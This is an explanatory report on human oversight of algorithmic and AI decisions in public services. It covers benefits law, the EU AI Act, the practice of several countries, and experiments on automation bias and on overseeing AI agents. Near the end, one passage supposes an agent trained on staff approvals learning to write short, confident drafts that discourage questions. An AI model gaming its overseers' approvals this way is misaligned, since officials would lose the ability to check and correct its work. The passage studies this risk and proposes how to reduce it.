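An office that involves its staff meaningfully in a decision does not have to provide the four safeguards. The claimant loses her right to contest the decision under data protection law and gets instead a review that she cannot observe. She may keep other rights, such as an appeal to a tribunal, depending on the kind of decision.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials' older duty to inform themselves before deciding can fill part of this gap. In the 1970s the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the previous council's plan to abolish selection, because he doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House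 of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Huq would extend this duty from the facts of a case to the system that gives the advice. For example, a licensing authority might refuse licences to drivers largely because of a risk score that a supplier developed abroad. Besides checking each driver's record, the authority should ask whether the score suits this kind of decision and how reliable it is for local drivers. Its duty to inquire would grow with its reliance on the score.

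Courts leave authorities a lot of room to decide how much information they need. Huq explains that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough, and it isn't sufficient that further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that courts can adapt the existing standard, because a system's reliability may be central to a decision that depends heavily on it. Courts also expect better information from an authority with wide discretion, which would help in cases where a score does least to determine the decision.

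Huq's argument is persuasive about what an authority ought to know, but the cases behind it did not involve AI, and the duty does not require the authority to tell a claimant that a system was used. She would have to find this out herself and then go to court. A benefit claimant who can appeal may do better at a tribunal than in court, because the tribunal can re-examine the facts. The duty would be more useful against decisions that cannot be appealed, such as DWP's suspensions of payments.

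### Preparatory tasks and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system's risk mainly by how an office uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming those benefits. A system used for these purposes can be high-risk even if an official makes every decision.

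Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also do one of four kinds of limited work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- comparing decisions with earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result;
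- a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that sorts incoming letters by type could be exempt from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, but a program that profiles people never can be. A ministry therefore cannot avoid those rules by calling a claimant's risk score preparatory. The CJEU also rejected the argument that a score is merely preparatory in the SCHUFA case.

AI summaries are harder to classify. Summarising a disability claimant's file looks like preparation, but a summary can leave out a doctor's letter. The classification then depends largely on whether the summary materially influences the officer's decision. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

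Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although knowing about the bias may not prevent it. Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The office must also tell people when such a system makes or assists with decisions about them. Article 22C does not give British claimants this right when AI only advises. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to a commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

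None of these duties applies to benefit systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date for this group of systems as 2 December 2027. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems that public authorities already used had until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to an online copy of *Article 111, EU AI Act*. An authority that installed a system early could therefore have used it for years without these duties, though the GDPR applies throughout.

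The Act also excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, so a hand-coded benefits calculator would not count as an AI system even if it wrongly refused thousands of claimants.

### Germany and Canada

In Germany, whether an authority can fully automate a decision depends on the type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in applying the law. Tax and social security have their own rules, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

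This approach avoids having to measure how carefully an official read a file. A lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether the authority had a choice. But a decision without discretion can still be difficult. Whether two claimants live together as a couple has only one right answer in law, yet it may take an interview to find out. German law partly deals with this by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the claimant raises and the automatic procedure would miss. Section 35a also does not limit the use of a score as advice in discretionary cases, where most of the difficulties with risk scores arise.

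Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds much of the federal government, covers both systems that assist officials and systems that replace them. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each project at one of four impact levels, depending on how badly a decision could affect people and how easily the effects could be reversed. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

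Linking human involvement to impact is consistent with the argument for a higher threshold when a wrong decision does more harm. A mistaken refusal of a parking permit is easier to correct than a mistaken deportation. The Canadian approach also saves officials' time for cases where it might do the most good. But it relies most on people where the harm is greatest, and the final human decision protects nobody if the official always agrees with the system. Departments also assess the impact of their own projects, which gives them a reason to understate it.

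### Australia and South Africa

A citizen can also lose out when a machine's output does not count as a decision, as happened in an Australian case. A taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter that seemed to let him settle his tax debt, including interest, with a lump sum. An official had generated the letter by entering some details into a template and had not checked the full text. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 most of the judges on a federal appeal court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge dissented, arguing that the law had to keep up with how governments now make decisions.

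The government has since started a broader reform, following the Royal Commission into Robodebt. In 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the federal effort. Separately, changes to the Privacy Act due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information by computer programs that make significant decisions, or do something substantially and directly related to making them. The requirement covers some decision support, but a general privacy policy will not tell a claimant whether a program affected her own case.

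South Africa's courts have dealt with automation through constitutional rights. In May 2020 the country introduced a grant for people with no income, now worth 370 rand (about US$23) a month. Regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the automated result as final. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. One test was whether any money had come into the account, though a deposit could be a loan or money held for somebody else.

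About 16 million people received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did by 2022, when the government estimated that 18.3 million were in the target group. These totals do not show how many people the checks wrongly refused. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

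As with Robodebt, adding an official would not have helped if she had to apply the same rule. Applicants needed someone who could accept that a deposit was a loan, but the only appeal was also online. The constitutional challenge could address the test, which a rule about human involvement would not have changed.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk and lending with Chen, criticizes these rules most directly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override a system, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful.

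His first objection is that, in practice, people are often bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and neither explanations nor a formal power to override it reliably improves their judgment. A legislature that requires oversight is therefore relying on an ability that most officials have not been shown to have.

His second objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm. A ministry might hesitate to buy an inaccurate or unfair system that would work alone. If the law requires an official to check each result, the ministry can present the official as the safeguard and buy the system anyway. The rule then gives the system undeserved legitimacy, and the official may become a moral crumple zone.

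Green's proposal would reverse the order by requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm for this kind of decision at all. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that people could do what the plan required. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could adopt the system. For a benefits score, the agency might give officers old files, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and count how many of the errors they catch. If they caught hardly any, the agency could not list their review as a safeguard.

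Testing takes time and money, and a small council may have too few cases to learn much. Officers may also be more careful during a test than in their daily work, and a public review could become as perfunctory as the official's signature. Still, an agency that cannot test its safeguard has a poor basis for telling claimants that it works.

Defenders of oversight can reply that removing the person would also remove a check and a route to redress. Call workers in Allegheny County seem to have compensated for some wrong scores even though nobody knew the scores were wrong. A person can also listen to an explanation that the form doesn't allow for. Green does not propose removing people, so this reply does not refute him, but it would count against a ministry that used his evidence as an excuse to cut staff.

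The reply is stronger for some kinds of human role than for others. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, in which someone reviews an automated decision afterwards at the affected person's request. Suppose a program produces 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Officers could spend two minutes checking each refusal before it is sent and catch five of the errors. Or the office could send all the refusals and spend the same 2,000 minutes on reviews for the 50 people who ask for one, 20 of whom were wrongly refused. With 40 minutes for each review, officers might correct 16 of those 20 refusals.

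In this example, intervention corrects more errors for the same effort. But all the wrongly refused claimants have to wait, and 30 of them never ask for intervention. They may be ill, unable to follow the letter, or may assume that the computer was right. A right to human intervention would protect these 30 only if the office also looked for wrong refusals that nobody had challenged.

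## Arranging the official's share of the work, from risk scores to AI agents

Green proposes that agencies show that their officials make a system safer. To do this, an agency must first decide what result it wants. The most ambitious aim is complementarity, in which the official and the system do better together than either would alone. Teams rarely achieve this in experiments, but the exceptions give some idea of how to divide the work.

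### When people and algorithms do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose between set options, as most benefits officers do. When people produced open-ended work, such as a text, the combination did 0.19 better than whichever was better alone, though that could be chance.

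The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The table shows the percentage of right answers in two of them. The last column shows a calculated figure for how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

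| Task | People | AI | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |

In both tasks, people and the AI together could have done much better than either alone. The people judging hotel reviews were barely more accurate than chance, so they had little basis for knowing when to reject the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

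This is awkward for public bodies, which often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff do. However, the participants in these two tasks had only the same review or picture as the AI, whereas a caseworker can get information the system lacks, for example by telephoning a school.

Experiments on generative AI show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find these experiments and extract the results, covering 420 papers by October 2026. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the update is not direct evidence about risk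 scores.

Not every office needs complementarity. If the law requires an official to decide, what matters is whether she does better with the system than without it, and in most experiments people did. The comparison with the system alone matters where the office could lawfully automate. Sometimes neither helping the official nor replacing her improves decisions. In the randomised bail trial, risk recommendations had not made judges more accurate, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) found that replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would have made the decisions worse.

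People may find it easier to improve on an AI system's answers when its confidence helps show which ones are right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how likely they were to give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. When that likelihood was 10 percentage points higher, the advantage of participants using the advice over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, was about two points greater. An office choosing between two equally accurate systems therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

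One way to divide the work is to have people concentrate on the cases where the AI is unsure, with the AI's help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items. One kind of AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on items the AI had right, but by only 5 points on items it had wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers see this as overreliance. If so, it was mild, because people did no worse on the items the AI had wrong than they had without help.

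Another approach is to give the person and the system different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average result was favourable but consistent with no effect. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results when compared with people alone and with whichever of the person or the system did better alone. An office therefore has good reason to try dividing the work, but the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways too, so it may not see the same benefit.

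### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

An officer who sees a high score first may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it. If she writes down her own view before seeing the score, she can compare the two, and an auditor can later see whether the score changed her mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table gives percentages and combines the last three designs.

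| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a delay or extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64 | 48 |

The delay or extra step made people less likely to follow wrong advice, although they still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that participants also rejected more good advice. Based on a rough calculation from the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right was 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once.

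Choosing first was not detectably better than waiting half a minute, so the benefit may have come from the pause. People who enjoy demanding thought gained most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an office that chose its software by asking staff which screen they preferred might choose the wrong one.

Evidence from more serious decisions is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found that such designs make automation bias worse.

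The child-protection teams in Douglas County give another reason for caution. They had already formed a view when they saw the score, and they mostly explained the score away if it differed from their view. An official who has put her view in writing might defend it even more firmly.

### Giving the official information the system lacks

An official who has only the data behind the score will find it hard to tell when the score is wrong. She can add more if she has a recent letter, a conversation with the claimant or the power to make a home visit. In the Colorado child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills found that teams that could see the score were better at choosing, among the children with the highest scores, those who had recently been to hospital with signs of possible maltreatment. The teams had no direct access to medical records, so they must have recognised the danger from other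 information, perhaps the new allegation.

Gathering the information takes time. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 housing claims and gets 100 wrong, 60 of them because a tenancy has changed since the claimant last updated their details. An officer could leave the arithmetic to the program and call every claimant to find out what has changed. At five minutes a call, this would correct those 60 errors and take 83 hours. If 50 of the 60 are among the 200 claims with the oldest details, calling only those claimants would correct 50 errors in 17 hours.

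The office also has to decide how to present the system's findings. *Just Following AI Orders* reports an experiment in which clinicians and members of the public chose between medical help and the police for someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased algorithm told them what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm presented the same kind of bias as a descriptive flag instead of an instruction, their choices stayed unbiased. An office could similarly display "income record differs from claim" without adding "suspend payment". The officer would then have to work out what the difference means, which is part of her job but takes longer.

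### Deciding in a group

Colleagues can notice different errors. If three officers each have a 40% chance of spotting a particular error and work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 78%. If whatever makes one officer miss it, such as a misleading score at the top of the page, makes the others miss it too, the chance stays at 40%. Three officers who read the file separately and write down their views before talking are therefore likely to catch more errors than three who start by looking at the score together.

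Spotting the error helps only if the rest of the team listens. A junior worker may say nothing after her supervisor has spoken, and a group can discuss a correct objection and still reject it. One worker in Douglas County persuaded her whole team to reverse a decision, but only after a high score prompted her to speak up.

The Colorado trial cannot show how much the group contributed, because teams made the decisions both with and without the score. Group decisions also take a lot of staff time. A 12-minute discussion of a report among five people uses an hour, which may be reasonable when a child could be in danger but is hard to justify for a routine benefit advance. An office could reserve group decisions for cases where a wrong decision would be hard to reverse, or where one officer and the system disagree.

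### Planting known errors

When a program is usually right, an officer gets little practice at catching its mistakes and seldom learns which ones she missed. The office can give her practice by inserting cases with known errors and telling her soon afterwards whether she caught them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests for people who oversee AI. If an overseer misses the planted errors, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

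This proposal seems a promising answer to Bainbridge's worry about people who monitor a machine that rarely fails, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested it. A few planted errors are also a poor measure of one person's skill. An officer who catches 12 of 20 might have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%. A whole team's results would be more informative and less threatening to individuals.

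Planted errors also test officers only on mistakes that somebody has thought of. An officer could become expert at spotting altered dates and still miss a score that is too high for everyone from one neighbourhood. Finally, the office must make sure it removes each false case before it affects anyone, for example by stopping a real claimant's payment.

### Logging and auditing overrides

Auditors need to know the reasons for overrides, because they cannot tell from a count alone whether the overrides were justified. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives the example of Virginia's sentencing tool. The state counted how often judges departed from the tool's recommendations but did not ensure that auditors could see the reasons for individual departures. Economists therefore found the racial pattern in those departures only by analysing many cases together.

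Lumbroso proposes that the record of every important decision state what would have reversed it. An officer would write "Approved because the landlord confirmed the tenancy, and I would have refused without that letter" instead of "Approved after considering all the evidence." A second officer could then use the record to predict how the first would decide the same case without the letter. If the first officer decides such cases differently from her prediction, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

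Lumbroso's examples come from software projects, and he presents them as illustrations, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a benefits office. But the method applies to agreement as well as overrides, so staff could not avoid giving reasons by always agreeing.

Spending one extra minute writing reasons on each of 40 files adds 40 minutes to an officer's day, so an office might ask for a full reason in a random tenth of cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that take less effort to collect, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. Faster reviews are ambiguous, though, because the officer may have stopped reading or may have become better at the work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures. An officer who knows that two-minute reviews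 look suspicious can leave the file open longer without reading it.

### Protecting time and attention for review

An office can easily use up the time it meant to set aside for checking. Suppose a program cuts the work on a file from 20 minutes to 10. If managers then double the daily quota, officers have no more time for doubtful cases than before and can expect twice as many of them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume, enforcing breaks, and rotating staff between work with and without AI. Rotation would also help staff keep their skills, but all three measures reduce the savings that justified buying the system.

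Time alone may not be enough for good oversight if the work is dull and seems to change nothing. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a light load by the standards of a benefits office. The tutors still found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect.

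The researchers then added a filter to the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to examine, which made the work more interesting. They also gave tutors a way to share examples, which gave them some contact with one another. The tutors still doubted whether the work mattered, with good reason, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study covered only eight tutors at one university, but a caseworker who reports the same fault every week and never sees it corrected would probably react similarly. An office could tell staff what it did about each fault they reported, which would take little extra work if it was already acting on the reports.

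### Letting a system grant but not refuse

An office can let a program approve clear cases and send only the rest to officials. Canada's immigration department began sorting some visitor-visa applications this way in 2018. Its system can find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. The advances scheme at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) works similarly.

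The rule takes into account that a wrong refusal usually harms an applicant more than a wrong approval harms the public. It also gives most people a quick answer. Its fairness to the others depends on who they are and what happens to them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 are eligible. The program approves 600 applications and sends 400 to officers, with these results for two groups of applicants:

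| | Approved by the program | Sent to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, group A | 480 | 120 |
| Eligible, group B | 114 | 186 |
| Not eligible | 6 | 94 |

The program has refused nobody, but it has approved 80% of eligible people in group A and only 38% in group B, perhaps because it had fewer past cases like group B's. Group B makes up a third of the eligible applicants but 61% of those who have to wait for an officer. If the visa is for a funeral or the benefit is for this week's food, a long wait has much the same effect as a refusal. The wait may be harder to challenge, though, because there is no decision to appeal.

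The wait depends on staffing. If officers can handle 250 applications a week, they would need four weeks to clear all 1,000 without the program. With it, they can clear the remaining 400 in less than two, so even people in the slower queue wait less. But if the office uses the program to justify cutting capacity to 50 a week, the last people in that queue will wait eight weeks. The same rule can therefore help or harm these applicants, depending on staffing decisions that its designers do not control.

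Officers may also treat these applicants with more suspicion. Among all applicants, 10% are ineligible, compared with 24% in the human queue. An officer used to finding problems in about a quarter of files may read an ambiguous document less generously. She might also assume that the program found a problem with the application, when it may only have lacked data.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. An office could refer cases without telling officers why, as DWP does, set a maximum waiting time for the human queue, and publish approval rates for different groups. Sending officers a random sample of clear cases would help it find people like the six whom the program wrongly approved. Without that sample, nobody would look at their applications again, and the office might believe its program makes no mistakes. A more accurate program would shorten the slower queue, but the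 people still in it would need the same protection.

### What a summary leaves out

The systems discussed so far produce a score, a flag or an approval. Language models can also read and write text, which makes them useful to anyone who handles long case files. In a 2025 Local Government Association survey of British councils, which Lyu and colleagues cite, 95% were using or exploring generative AI. Only 3% of the councils that answered a related consultation had banned it completely from their devices.

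A case summary condenses information the office already has, which resembles the analysis stage of the four-stage model, but it also selects what the official will see. She can at least question a wrong risk score because the number is in front of her, but if a summary omits a doctor's letter, nothing on the screen will make her suspicious.

The social worker who caught the mistake in Copilot's summary presumably knew what the assessment should have contained. A colleague new to the case who used the summary instead of reading the file could easily have missed the mistake. The incident comes from one interviewee's second-hand account, so it shows how the safeguard can work and how it could fail, but not how often either happens. Councils are unlikely to know, because Lyu and colleagues' participants said that error rates and near misses rarely feature in their discussions of AI.

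Reading the summary first may affect how an official interprets the documents. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog lead. The summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

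Choosing a dog lead for a friend is very different from deciding a disability claim, and an experienced caseworker may be harder to sway. Still, given the finding, an officer could take the precaution of reading the claimant's own statement and the newest piece of evidence before using the summary to navigate the rest of the file. This would take up some of the time the summary was meant to save, but reading the whole file first would take up nearly all of it.

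Linking each sentence of a summary to its source would also help. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources helped them tell the two apart. But links let an officer check only what the summary includes. To find what it leaves out, she needs a list of every document in the file that clearly marks the ones the summary did not use.

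Some information is harder for a model to recognise even when it is in the file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. The researchers used language models to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The models could help show whether a case was progressing or had drifted from the plan. But they failed to detect the developments practitioners most wanted help with, which took social-work training to interpret.

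This suggests using the model to find the notes about a goal and leaving the caseworker to judge whether the parent has changed. The researchers ran Llama 3.1, an older model, on local machines to protect families' privacy. A newer model might miss less, but many agencies will also be restricted in where they can send such notes.

### When an agent takes many small steps

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Given a disability claim, it might look up the claimant's records, decide which doctor to contact, write to that doctor, summarise the reply and draft a decision. An official who approves only the draft becomes involved after the agent has made most of the choices that shaped it. If the agent wrote to a doctor who had seen the claimant once and ignored the specialist who had treated her for years, the draft may still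 follow from the evidence in front of the official.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's choices about what to include and how to present it as small exercises of discretion. If an agent makes 30 such choices with a 1% chance of a mistake in each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 26%, assuming that the mistakes are independent and the agent corrects none of them. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but the official cannot tell from the final draft which ones are.

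Asking the official to approve every step is not a solution, because people who face a stream of requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission and requiring approval before consequential actions. The official could also review related steps in a batch, and software could check anything that needs no judgment.

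For the disability claim, the agent could look up records and sort documents by itself. It would stop for the official's decision before contacting anyone outside the office, because it cannot take back a letter, and before ending the search for evidence, because the official cannot consider what the agent never collected. It would stop again before telling the claimant the result. The official would then make three decisions instead of 30, and the first two would come early enough to affect the result. The office would still have to test whether those were the right places to stop.

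Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train an agent on users' approvals, treating each one as a sign that the agent did well. If tired officials approve whatever is short and confident, the agent could learn over time to write short, confident drafts that discourage questions. An office could reduce this risk by judging its agents on independent audits rather than on how often staff click "approve".

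### Approvals that end when the work begins

Public bodies' procedures for approving new technology do not fit AI agents well. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies. Project teams typically consulted separate specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility when they started a project, used a new kind of data or moved from a prototype to the next stage. These specialists could veto a project, but their involvement generally ended once they had approved it.

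That makes some sense for a program whose rules stay the same until someone changes them. An agent can encounter a new combination of documents, tools and requests every day, and no specialist unit could approve each one. Schmitz and colleagues therefore conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination.

But those departments have little capacity to spare. Interviewees said that staff outside digital units often had few digital skills and very heavy workloads, and that overseeing imperfect tools felt like an additional burden. Some project teams also scaled back their plans before showing them to the specialists, to avoid a long dispute. Agencies that included specialists in the project team from the start reported better results. The six interviewees were recruited through a course on AI and cannot represent German government,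 and they mostly described older kinds of digital project. But giving one-off approval to a system that keeps acting is a problem regardless of the sample size.

### Testing an agent before it handles real cases

An office that cannot watch every step has more reason to test the agent thoroughly beforehand. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm and colleagues concluded that a benchmark useful to a public body should use realistic public-sector tasks and link them into a whole process, since a mistake in gathering evidence affects every later step. It should also report what the system costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

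The researchers examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all these criteria. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in measures other than performance. A language model helped classify the papers and experts checked its work, so a few classifications may be wrong. An agent that scores highly on existing benchmarks may well be good at administrative work too, but the scores do not show whether it will give a claimant with an unusual history the same attention as everyone else.

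Research on older systems can only partly substitute for research on AI agents. In their typology of public-sector AI, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% of the papers they reviewed justified their research by referring to one type of system but studied another. Most research on officials in child protection, courts and employment offices concerns a single score or recommendation. It is a reasonable guide to how people treat advice, but those officials did not have to supervise a system that also gathered evidence.

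An agency can build a test from its own closed cases. For example, it could take 200 disability claims, remove the names, and add one decisive document to each of 50 files, such as a specialist's letter buried among appointment notices. It would run the agent on all 200 claims and record whether the agent used each added document and whether its draft decision was right. Officials would then review the drafts under their normal workload. If the agent missed ten of the documents and the officials found eight, the agency would have some evidence that its review works. If they found only one, the agency would learn, before any claimant did, that it had to change how officials review the drafts.
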